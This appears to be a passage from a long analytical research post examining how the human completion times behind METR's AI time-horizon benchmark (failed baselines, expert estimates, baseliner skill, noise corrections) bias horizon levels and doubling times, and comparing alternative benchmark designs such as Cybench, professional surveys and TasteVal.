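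These numbers are only an illustration, and METR uses estimates instead of measured times for tasks where nobody succeeds. But the example shows that two opposite errors can distort the trend even when the average rating is about right.

### When stronger people do the harder tasks

The ratings would also distort the trend if the baseliners' skill varied with task length. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias.

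Suppose one engineer works twice as fast as another. Both attempt a short task, which takes the faster engineer 30 minutes and the slower one an hour. Only the faster engineer attempts a longer task, finishing in two hours when the slower one would have needed four.

METR's method rates the short task at 42 minutes, the geometric mean of the two engineers' times, and the long task at two hours. This makes the long task appear 2.8 times as long as the short one, or 1.5 doublings, when for either engineer it is four times as long, or two doublings. If agents take a year to progress from the short task to the long one, the published doubling time is eight months when it should be six.

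METR had a reason to give the longest tasks to the people most likely to finish them. Kwa and colleagues write that they were trying to obtain successful baselines, and a failed attempt at a long task can cost a full day's pay without producing a usable time. It is unknown whether METR's staff assigned tasks this way.

Counting only successful attempts can produce the same pattern even if METR assigns people to tasks at random, because only the faster people finish long tasks within the eight-hour limit.

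METR also used different people for the shortest tasks. Its own staff did those that take under a minute, and contractors did the rest. If the staff are faster, the ratings for the shortest tasks are too low, which would partly offset the bias for the longest tasks. But people probably differ little in how fast they can answer a two-second question.

One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, expects errors that vary with task length to have little effect on the long-run doubling time. The recent trend is more sensitive to these errors. If the people who did eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did one-hour tasks, the ratings would show two doublings between them instead of three.

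Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the baseliners whose ability they were especially confident in. This narrows the range of skill, but it does not show whether the strongest of them did the longest tasks.

### Testing for the bias

A proper test needs a record of every attempt, with the task, the time spent, the outcome and an anonymous code for the person. An analyst could then fit

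log t = d − a + e

where t is the time a person takes on a task, d is the task's length on a log scale, a is the person's speed, and e is everything else that made the attempt fast or slow. In the example above, the shared short task reveals that one engineer is twice as fast. The analyst can then predict the slower engineer's four hours on the long task and rate it at 2 hours 50 minutes, the geometric mean of two and four hours. The ratio between the two ratings is then four, as it should be.

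Psychologists use similar methods, known as item-response theory, to estimate test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Nguyen and Fithian apply these methods to AI agents. METR's original method simplifies the problem by using the human time as the task's difficulty, so it has no term for how fast the baseliners were.

METR's data might be just enough to test whether people's speed tends to rise with task length. HCAST has 563 attempts by about 140 people on 189 tasks. If about 62% succeeded, as in the subset that Kwa and colleagues used, there are some 350 successful times from which to estimate a speed for each person and a length for each task, about 330 values in all. Individual estimates would be very noisy, but the test doesn't require each person's exact speed. An analyst could assume that people's speeds follow a bell curve and estimate the relationship between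 speed and task length from all the data together. The analysis should include failed attempts as minimum times, because leaving them out would repeat the bias of counting only successes.

The analysis would work only if people's assignments overlapped. If one group did only short tasks and another did only long ones, no calculation could separate people's speed from the tasks' difficulty. The sample tasks that METR gave to applicants might provide this overlap, if enough applicants did the same one. Otherwise METR would have to ask some of its long-task baseliners to do a few short tasks, which would cost far less than timing the long tasks again.

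## What is done when nobody has completed the task under test conditions?

If no baseliner has finished a task, METR rates it by estimating how long a skilled person would need. For the first version of the suite, Kwa and colleagues used measured times for 148 tasks and estimates for 21 HCAST tasks.

### How METR makes an estimate

The nearest thing to a baseline is a quality-assurance run, in which someone works through a new task to check that the instructions are clear and the scoring works. METR uses the completion times from these runs for some tasks. The tester has done the work, but not under the conditions METR sets for baselines. The recorded time may be too short if the tester discussed the task with its author beforehand, or too long if a broken scoring program delayed them.

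METR can also start from a similar task with a measured time. Suppose three baseliners took about two hours on one task, and an estimator judges that a harder version involves five times as much work. The estimate is then ten hours. It combines the error in the measured time, about 0.45 on the log scale for three people, with the error in the judgement. If the estimator is typically wrong by a factor of two (0.69 on the log scale), the combined error is

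√(0.45² + 0.69²) ≈ 0.83

or a factor of about 2.3. One successful baseline has an error of 0.78, so this estimate is worth about as much as timing one person, as long as the estimator has no consistent bias.

In other cases an expert has to estimate the completion time from the task itself. An expert who has read the solution can easily overlook the wrong turns that would take up much of a baseliner's time. Adding up estimates for the parts of a long task doesn't solve this, because the expert may leave out parts that only become apparent during the work.

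METR's definition of a task also limits how far estimators can rely on adding up the times for a task's parts. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a long task should be a single piece of work that people can't trivially split. If an estimator could time every part of a task separately, METR probably wouldn't count it as long.

### Where the estimates are

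Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, and their share grew in Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 revision. The figures for tasks of eight hours or more come from METR, and Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis gives the share for the whole newer suite.

| | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks without a measured time | 21 (12%) | about 66 (29%) |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
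| Of those, without a measured time | 8 (57%) | 26 (84%) |

The five measured tasks are probably the RE-Bench problems, which have a fixed rating, so all completion times above eight hours seem to be estimates.

This matters when comparing a model just below that point with one just above it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, a gain of 1.2 doublings. If the estimates were all twice as long as they should be, and this doubled the newer model's horizon, its true horizon would be about six hours and the gain only 0.2 doublings. If they were all half as long as they should be, and this halved its horizon, the gain would be 2.2 doublings. The real effect would be smaller because shorter tasks with measured times also influence the curve.

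If the errors of 0.83 were independent, they would average out to about 16% across 26 tasks. But the same few people may have made most of the estimates, and they may all tend to guess too low.

### Estimates and measured times on SWE-bench Verified

Testing estimates requires tasks that have both an estimate and a measured time. A few such tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, the set of open-source software problems on which Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis. Annotators had sorted its problems into bands by estimated completion time, and METR's baseliners attempted some of the problems.

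| Annotators' estimate | Baseliners' times |
|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (four tasks) | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours (two tasks) | 2 to 3 hours |

The geometric mean for the four easy tasks is 33 minutes, more than twice the top of their band. The two longer tasks took about as long as the annotators expected.

The annotators may have been poor at estimating easy tasks, or their estimates may have been accurate for the engineer they were told to imagine, who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. METR's contractors had not done so. If getting oriented takes about 25 minutes whatever the size of the fix, a ten-minute fix takes a contractor 35 minutes, while a two-and-a-half-hour fix takes just under three hours. That would produce much the same pattern even if the annotators made no mistakes.

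Four tasks is also a very small sample, especially when the slowest took ten times as long as the fastest. The usual small-sample method gives a 95% range of about six minutes to three hours for the typical easy task, so even the claim that such tasks usually take contractors more than 15 minutes is uncertain.

Still, these times show how an error concentrated in easy tasks can shorten the doubling time. On METR's own tasks, the horizons of 2024 models doubled every 143 days. At that pace, the horizon would take 2.2 doublings, or about 309 days, to grow from 33 minutes to about two and a half hours, the typical contractor times for the two groups above.

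On the annotators' scale, the harder tasks are at about two hours, the geometric mean of their band's limits. The time for the easy tasks is less clear because the "under 15 minutes" band has no lower limit, so the analyst has to choose a number to represent it.

| Number used for "under 15 minutes" | Doublings from there to two hours | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.0 | 103 days |
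| 7.5 minutes | 4.0 | 77 days |
| 4 minutes | 4.9 | 63 days |

The models improve by exactly the same amount in each row, and only the scale differs.

Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, which is within the range in the table. So errors in the easy tasks could explain the whole gap, but the calculation depends on six tasks and a somewhat arbitrary number.

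Other explanations are unrelated to human times. Kwa and colleagues used published SWE-bench scores instead of running all the models, so newer models may have had better scaffolds than older ones. The problems come from public repositories, and newer models may have seen more of the solutions in training. Developers also had a reason to train their models for such a widely watched benchmark. The trend covers little more than a year, from late 2023 through 2024, so a few unusual models could change it considerably.

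METR could run a better test on its own suite by asking its estimators to rate tasks that already have measured times, without showing them those times. With well over a hundred such tasks, METR could see whether the estimates tend to be too long or too short and whether the bias changes with task length. This would work best for tasks of up to about four hours. For tasks close to eight hours, the measured times are too short because METR counts only the people who finished.

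For longer tasks, the agents' results can be used to check the estimates indirectly. If agents found 16-hour tasks no harder than eight-hour ones, either the estimates would be wrong or human time would no longer predict difficulty for AI. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots of how difficulty for agents varies with human time, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

### What long baselines would cost

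METR could replace many of the estimates by paying people to finish the tasks, but the cost rises quickly with task length. The table gives the cost of three successful baselines for one task at METR's base rate of $100 an hour, assuming that failed attempts last as long as successful ones.

| Task length | If everyone succeeds | If half the people fail |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $2,400 | $4,800 |
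| 40 hours (a working week) | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Under the formulas in METR's recruitment notice, three people who finished a 40-hour task would also earn a total of $10,000 in bonuses. Timing 30 such tasks, with half the attempts failing, would therefore cost just over $1 million, compared with the about $150,000 that METR spent on all its original baselining. It would take 7,200 hours of work, nearly three times the 2,529 hours in all the baselines that Kwa and colleagues used.

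Staff time adds to the cost, since METR has to match people to tasks, fix broken tasks and review the recordings. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post about the suite, estimated that the HCAST and RE-Bench baselines took several researcher-years and were still incomplete. If that is right, staff time probably cost more than the contractors did. The commenter expected the difficulty of building and baselining tasks to grow exponentially.

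Long baselines also take a lot of calendar time. A contractor who works ten hours a week needs four weeks for a 40-hour task and about 17 weeks for a month-long one. Model horizons have recently been doubling about every four months, so the best models' horizons might double while METR is timing a contractor on a month-long task.

People are more likely to drop out of long tasks, too. If baseliners had a 5% chance each working day of leaving for another job or losing interest, 77% would complete a five-day task but only 34% would complete a 21-day one. A baseliner who left after 15 full days would have earned $12,000 and given METR only a lower bound on the completion time. People who were stuck would probably leave more often than people making good progress, which would add to the bias from counting only successes.

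An expert can estimate how long a task takes in a small fraction of the time needed to complete it. For $24,000, METR could get three successful baselines for one week-long task or pay for 240 hours of expert judgement at the same hourly rate. When a suite needs dozens of long tasks, it makes sense to estimate most of the completion times, but METR would still need to time people on a few tasks to find out whether the estimates were biased.

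### Why METR warned about horizons above 16 hours

METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, in the same update as its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. By then the suite had few tasks that the best models could not do, and the human completion times for most of its hardest tasks were estimates. Both problems make a long time horizon less reliable, but only the shortage of hard tasks explains why METR's confidence intervals were so wide.

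The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that are estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five, which provide most of the evidence for the limit of its ability.

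METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the suite, with some tasks appearing more than once and others not at all, and fitting the curve again each time. In a simplified version that draws 19 long tasks each time, an average of five are tasks that Opus 4.6 never solved. About 9% of draws include two or fewer of these, which makes the model look able to do almost any task, and about 10% include eight or more, which makes it look much weaker.

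The uncertainty is greater on the high side. The top of the interval is 5.5 times the central estimate, while the bottom is less than half of it. The model's success on METR's many tasks shorter than 12 hours rules out a very short horizon, but METR has few tasks long enough to rule out a very long one.

When a horizon is longer than most of the tasks, it depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. If an agent passes 75% of eight-hour tasks and METR has little data on anything longer, a slope like GPT-5's (0.57 per doubling) gives a horizon of about 30 hours, while a slope like Opus 4.5's (0.40) gives about 54 hours.

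METR treats every human time as exact, so uncertainty in the estimated times does not widen its intervals. Its January revision more than doubled the number of long tasks, which lowered the top of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR had estimated the lengths of most of the added tasks, and the number of long tasks with measured times fell by one.

If METR timed several people on each of its current long tasks, its time horizon estimates might change a lot, but their confidence intervals could stay about as wide.

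### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's November 2026 update includes much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage of tasks that models fail, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Kinniment and colleagues cover the ratings in an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining.

Faisal's figure of about 40 hours for the best models therefore depends mainly on people's judgement of how long the tasks would take. If the estimates were consistently double the true times, the true horizon would be about 20 hours, and if they were consistently half, it would be about 80 hours, or two working weeks.

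Some of the new tasks are even harder to estimate a time for. Newsroom America describes one in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and found none of them useful. A person could write a poor evaluation in an afternoon or spend months on a good one, so an estimator would first have to decide how good the result must be.

Cotra guessed in March that agents would have horizons of over 100 hours on METR's kind of software task by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. The reported horizon of 40 hours may not mean the guess was wrong, because a 2.5-fold error in the estimated times would be enough to account for the difference.

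## How far do these choices move the published results?

Some choices about human times affect the length of the horizons and others affect how fast they grow. Both effects can be measured by how much they shift a forecast date. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), which is 6.5 doublings beyond o3's 110 minutes. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, models would reach that horizon 207 days later than forecast. The delay would be about 135 days if the published doubling time were 10% too short.

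### METR's checks in 2025

Kwa and colleagues tested their forecast by randomly varying the data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error. They redrew the tasks, the agents' runs and the set of models, and tried ten combinations of fitting settings. The random errors they added to the human times barely moved the forecast. Their 95% interval for the doubling time, which leaves out errors in the human times, runs from 166 to 240 days. Over 6.5 doublings, the two ends of that interval give dates about 16 months apart.

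METR trusts the growth rate more than any single horizon because models share many of the errors. Tasks with the same human time differ widely in difficulty, so a suite that happens to contain easy tasks gives every model a longer horizon. A wrong time rating has a similar effect, since METR uses the same rating for every model. But only models with similar horizons share the error fully, so a mistake in an eight-hour task hardly affects GPT-2's two-second horizon.

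The random errors were independent across tasks, so this check accounts for noise but not for a bias that grows with task length. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that systematic biases might affect the forecast more.

Using only the fastest or only the slowest time on each task introduces a large bias. Where two people finished a task, switching from the faster time to the slower typically raises the rating by a factor of 2.4. When Kwa and colleagues report that their results stayed largely the same, they must mostly mean the growth rate.

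Rating tasks by their fastest successful baseline can still distort growth slightly if long tasks have fewer baselines. Suppose each short task has four successful baselines and each long task has two. This method would cut the short tasks' ratings to 45% of their true length and the long tasks' ratings to 64%, which would widen the measured gap between them by half a doubling. Over the nearly twelve doublings from GPT-2 to o3, this would shorten the estimated doubling time by about 4%.

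Keeping only the most trusted baseliners has a different drawback, because it leaves fewer times per task and so makes the ratings noisier.

Kwa and colleagues also tried leaving out SWAA. Without it, horizons doubled about every 172 days from 2023 to 2025, which is about 20% faster than the full suite's horizons grew from 2019 to 2025. Some of the difference probably comes from faster progress in the later years.

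### METR's checks on newer models

In March 2026, METR corrected the penalty term in its fitting method, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It then tested the effect of its other choices, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon was the most sensitive to them because it was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

METR first measured the noise in the human times. About 80% of single baselines are within a factor of three of the task's true length. Among tasks that were estimated before anyone completed them, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. The log standard deviation is 1.05 for an estimate and 0.78 for one baseline, so an estimate is about half as informative as a successful baseline.

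This comparison covers only tasks that someone finished, while METR now uses estimates mostly for longer tasks. METR also treated the estimates as right on average. The same pairs of times could show whether the estimates tend to be too long or too short.

METR can't remove the noise from its ratings, but it can add more and see what happens. In a technique called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), it multiplied the task lengths by random factors, created 200 datasets for each level of added noise, and calculated the horizons again. It then fitted a curve to the results:

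h(λ) = h(0) × exp(bλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise, as a multiple of the variance already present. The published horizon is h(0). Perfect human times would correspond to λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is h(0) × exp(−b).

For Opus 4.6, the correction reduces the horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The size of this reduction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150%.

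The correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it lowers growth as well as the newest horizons. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, 7.5 doublings below Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% removes 0.65 of those doublings and lengthens the doubling time for the period by nearly 10%. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was only 1.2 doublings, and more than half of it would disappear if Opus 4.5 needed no correction.

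METR repeated the calculation with other success curves. One version gives every agent at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however easy. Another uses the same slope for all models. The table shows the resulting horizons for Opus 4.6.

| Success curve | Before correction | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes (METR's method) | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
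| Separate slopes, at least 0.5% failure | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| One shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

The three versions differ by more than three and a half hours before the correction and by less than one hour after it, so noise in the human times seems to cause much of the disagreement.

The last column leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. With METR's method, excluding them gives a horizon less than half as long as the published one, at the bottom of METR's 95% interval.

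Even without the noise correction, leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons change by no more than 10%. METR traces the difference mainly to RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. A large part of Opus 4.6's horizon therefore depends on five tasks with a fixed rating. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

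As a simpler check for tasks with overestimated times, METR lowered every rating above eight hours to eight. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few badly overestimated long tasks can't explain the long horizons.

Errors in short time ratings can also change the horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's performance had only improved, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. A rating that is much too short could have the same effect, because a model that fails a one-hour task rated at two minutes appears to fail an easy one.

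### The reanalysis of November 2026

METR left failed baselines out of its March checks because including them would have required a different statistical model. ErnestScribbler included them in a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026.

The reanalysis also accounts for how the horizons and doubling times are affected by the uncertainty from timing only a few people and the uncertainty in estimates for tasks that nobody finished. The code is public, and AI wrote nearly all of it.

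The table converts the main results into doublings and into changes in the one-month forecast, using the doubling time of 207 days.

| Change to the human times | Effect on horizons | In doublings | Effect on the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count failed attempts | 28% to 47% longer | 0.36 to 0.56 | About 2½ to 4 months earlier |
| Assume a shared error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 1.2 | About 8 months earlier or later |
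| Include the uncertainty in each human time | Confidence intervals 14% wider | None | None |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failures would have little effect on growth, because even if the oldest model got the 28% correction and the newest got the 47% one, the two corrections differ by only a fifth of a doubling.

The correction for failed attempts may be too large. Its upper end is close to the error we would expect if everyone who failed were slower than everyone who succeeded, which is 1.5-fold at HCAST's overall success rate, though the error could be larger on long tasks. If METR is right that many people failed for reasons unrelated to the task, the horizons should rise by less.

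The 2.3-fold change assumes that METR's baseliners were all one standard deviation faster or slower than the people METR meant to measure. This is a hypothetical scenario, since nobody has measured such a bias. If it were true, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would instead be about five hours or about 28 hours.

METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. If ErnestScribbler measured the 14% increase in their width on a log scale, that factor becomes 2.2. The uncertainty from random errors in human times is then a little over half as large as the uncertainty METR already reports, assuming the two are independent.

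ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the difference in speed would have to be large to matter for the long-run trend. From GPT-2 to o3, the true doubling time would be 10% shorter than the published one only if the people on the longest tasks were about 2.5 times as fast as those on the shortest. Over three recent doublings, they would need to be only 26% faster for the same effect.

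### Human time as a scale of difficulty

All these checks keep METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In January 2026, METR suggested replacing this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. It had kept the straight line partly to make the method easy to understand. In March, it tried a separate spline for each model, but this did not improve its predictions.

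Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one spline for all the AI models in their October 2026 study:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, α is an AI model's ability, and β is a slope shared by all models. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can rise or level off but never fall. If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a shared slope.

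A second version of their statistical model also lets tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty, and lets related tasks resemble each other. It allows for repeated runs tending to end the same way. In METR's data, when one AI model attempted the same task repeatedly, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance.

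A model's 50% horizon is the time at which f equals α/β. Because f is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in ability in that range produces a large change in the horizon. Some of the new horizons in that range fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

This can change a doubling time considerably if the period starts in the flat stretch. Suppose GPT-4 had a horizon of 15 minutes instead of four, which would require only slightly more ability. The growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would then be 5.6 doublings instead of 7.5, and the doubling time would be a third longer, a bigger change than any in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

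METR's trend is more reliable as a measure of ability. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled each model's estimated ability (α) and plotted it against METR's horizons, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996). The corrected horizons matched METR's less closely. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because an ability estimate depends on the model's results at every task length, so a short flat stretch has little influence. The growth on METR's chart may therefore be real even where the labels in minutes are misleading.

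The best models are now well past the flat stretch, and for the strongest models in the study, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same success curves. But the curve could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, where that suite has no tasks. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, but Faisal says most of their times are estimates, and errors in those estimates could look like bends in the curve. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are accurate, and their method can't distinguish such errors from real bends.

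Running the agents more often would not help, because all runs of a task share the same human time. Zhao uses repeated runs to study how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. This assumes that short and long tasks vary in difficulty, relative to their length, in the same way, and that the selection of tasks has not changed that pattern.

METR's suite may not meet these conditions, because its long tasks rely most on estimates, and requiring a human success probably removes more of the hardest tasks among long tasks than among short ones.

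The doubling time also depends on assuming exponential growth. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found that four reasonable growth curves fit METR's January data about equally well but give very different forecasts. For forecasts several years ahead, the choice of curve may matter more than errors in the human times.

### The effects compared

Some of the effects below apply only to certain models, so they can't all be added up. For Opus 4.6, counting failed attempts would lengthen the horizon by 28% to 47%, while correcting for noise would shorten it by 36%. Together they would shorten it by 6% to 18%. For older models, only the increase would apply, so horizon growth would slow even though the newest horizon changed little.

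| Choice or source of error | Direction | Size | Level or growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only successful baselines | Makes horizons shorter | Counting failures adds 28% to 47% (ErnestScribbler) | Mainly level |
| Geometric instead of arithmetic mean | Makes horizons shorter | The arithmetic mean would add about 25% (METR) | Level |
| Noise in the human times, 50% horizon | Makes the best models' horizons longer | About 30%, possibly 0% to 60% (METR) | Level and recent growth |
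| Noise in the human times, 80% horizon | Makes horizons shorter | Correcting it adds about 20%, possibly 0% to 50% (METR) | Mainly level |
| Treating human times as exact | Makes confidence intervals too narrow | Including the uncertainty widens them by 14% (ErnestScribbler) | Neither |
| Baseliners all faster or slower than intended | Either | 2.3-fold in an assumed scenario (ErnestScribbler) | Level |
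| Stronger baseliners on harder tasks | Makes the doubling time longer | Not measured | Growth |
| Hourly pay and bonuses | Unclear | Not measured | Possibly both |
| Contractors instead of maintainers | Makes horizons longer | 5 to 18 times on four tasks from METR's own code (Kwa and colleagues) | Level, and growth if the delay is fixed |
| Time spent on instructions and submission | Makes ratings of short HCAST tasks longer | 25% to 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes (Kwa and colleagues) | Mainly growth at horizons of minutes |
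| Estimates instead of measured times | Unknown | 80% within a factor of four (METR) | Level and recent growth |
| Annotators' estimates on SWE-bench Verified | Makes the doubling time shorter | 70 days instead of 143, with other possible causes (Kwa and colleagues) | Growth |
| Log human time as the scale | Makes progress between 2 and 30 minutes look too large | Difficulty nearly flat in that range (Fithian) | Growth |
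| Comparing agents with the human success curve | Makes the doubling time shorter | 1.9 months instead of 6.8 (*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*) | Both |

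## Which other designs exist, and what would each repair?

Evaluators outside METR have obtained human times from competition records, document logs, surveys and professionals' own estimates. Others have given people and AI models the same budget and compared their results, so they don't need to rate tasks by time.

### First solve times in security competitions

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams attack deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string of text called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 challenges from four such competitions and measures each one's difficulty by how long the first team took to solve it. These times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

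The time the first team took to solve a challenge predicted AI results quite well in 2024. Without hints, no model solved a challenge that had taken that team more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at easier ones succeeded. The cutoff depended partly on the scaffold. When the US and UK AI safety institutes let a model take more steps, it solved a 75-minute challenge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) cautions that Cybench's difficulty labels do not always match how AI models perform.

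Competitions avoid two of METR's problems. Teams earn points, prizes and prestige for solving a challenge first, so they have no reason to work slowly. With hundreds of teams competing, somebody usually finishes even the hardest challenges. Cybench therefore has a recorded time of 25 hours for one challenge, whereas METR seems to have none above eight hours.

But the fastest of many teams is far from typical. The four competitions had between about 500 and 4,493 teams. If teams' times varied as much as those of METR's baseliners, the fastest of 500 would need about 9% of the median team's time, and the fastest of 4,493 about 6%. These figures are rough because nobody has checked whether times stay log-normal that far from the median. Still, they suggest a horizon measured in first-solve times would be many times shorter than one based on ordinary professionals' times.

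The trend could change too, because fewer teams attempt hard challenges. If 1,000 teams try an easy challenge and only ten try a hard one, the first solve would take about 8% of the median time on the easy challenge and 30% on the hard one. The ratio of the hard challenge's time to the easy one's would look almost four times too large, which makes the doubling time too short. The distortion is smaller if the ten teams are unusually strong.

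The clock causes errors in the other direction because it starts when the competition opens or the organizers release the challenge, so it includes any time the winning team spent on other challenges first. For the largest competition, which supplied 17 of the 40 challenges, Zhang and colleagues used the earliest time among the eight teams that had solved everything, so another team may well have been faster on an easy challenge.

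One rating also depends on a guess about when the clock should start. Four hours and 52 minutes into the competition, the organizers announced the first solves of a challenge called MOTP. Zhang and colleagues assumed MOTP was in the second group of challenges, released at the four-hour mark, because it was supposed to be easy, so they rated it at 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, the rating should be more than five times as long.

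Skill makes a similar difference. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that beginners took an average of three hours to solve one challenge, while experts took 37 minutes. That gap is nearly fivefold, or more than two doublings, though the groups were small.

### Timing and surveying professionals

Hiring professionals gives evaluators more control over whose time they measure. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) looks back on an earlier study that applied METR's method to five security benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. That earlier study relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates of human times, and all its longer tasks came from competitions.

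Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later worked with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours. The similar doubling times are mildly reassuring, though the two studies cover different models.

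With only ten experts, the level of the horizons is less certain. If security experts typically differ in speed by a factor of two, the average speed of ten of them would usually be off by about 25%. That error would affect every horizon equally if the same experts did both the short and the long tasks.

Office benchmarks use cheaper workers. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) measures how long junior workers take without a language model. At least two people do each task, and a third does it if their times differ substantially. Each task's time rating is the average of the two shortest valid times.

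Using junior workers makes the ratings longer than an experienced employee's time, but the averaging rule shortens them because a third attempt can lower a rating but never raise it. Suppose the first two people take 60 and 180 minutes, an average of 120. If the third takes 80 minutes, the rating falls to 70, the average of 60 and 80. If the third takes 240 minutes, the rating stays at 120.

OmegaUse-OfficeVal also estimates what each task would cost on the open market. Price may not be a good substitute for time, however. METR points out that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs.

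Document logs can provide completion times with almost no extra work. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests AI agents that browse the web and write up what they find, uses the edit history of finished example documents. Google records edits about every three minutes, and the log doesn't capture reading and thinking before the first edit. Debugging the scoring programs with these documents may also have added edits that the task did not require.

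Judging by the logs, a task takes about three hours on average. One controlled attempt at each of the 110 tasks would cost $4,950 at $15 an hour or $33,000 at METR's base rate, so much of the price of a human baseline depends on how skilled the person must be.

Some benchmarks ask professionals how long tasks take in real work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes one whose task writers had 14 years of experience on average. They reported a time for each task, and several independent reviewers from the same occupations checked and corrected the figures. These writers know the context that METR's contractors lack, so their times should be shorter and closer to an employee's. But the reviewers cannot correct an error they share with the writers, such as forgetting how long the tedious parts take.

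*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer work across many applications, likewise estimates that 70% of its tasks would take a skilled user over an hour. These estimates are shorter than they would be for an average user.

### Giving people and AI models the same budget

A fixed-budget comparison, like METR's RE-Bench, gives every participant the same resources and compares what they achieve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this design for eight open-ended AI research problems. The person or model under test chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours in total.

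Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 processor hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is two. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

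This design has no failed baselines to discard, because every attempt produces a score. It also needs no estimated completion times. But it compares each model's average over six runs with the best human attempt, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's. If experts vary in efficiency as much as METR's baseliners vary in speed, the best of three experts would need only about half as much computing time as a typical one. Opus 5.5's multiplier against a typical expert would then be about 4.5.

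Even without human times, the estimated rate of AI progress depends on how it is measured. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn instead compared final scores from the same runs, the models' results relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. They warn that a different budget, or stronger or weaker experts, could change the compute multiplier's doubling time.

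The human attempts cost an average of $9,123 each, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. At that average, 24 human attempts cost about $219,000, more than METR spent on all its original baselining.

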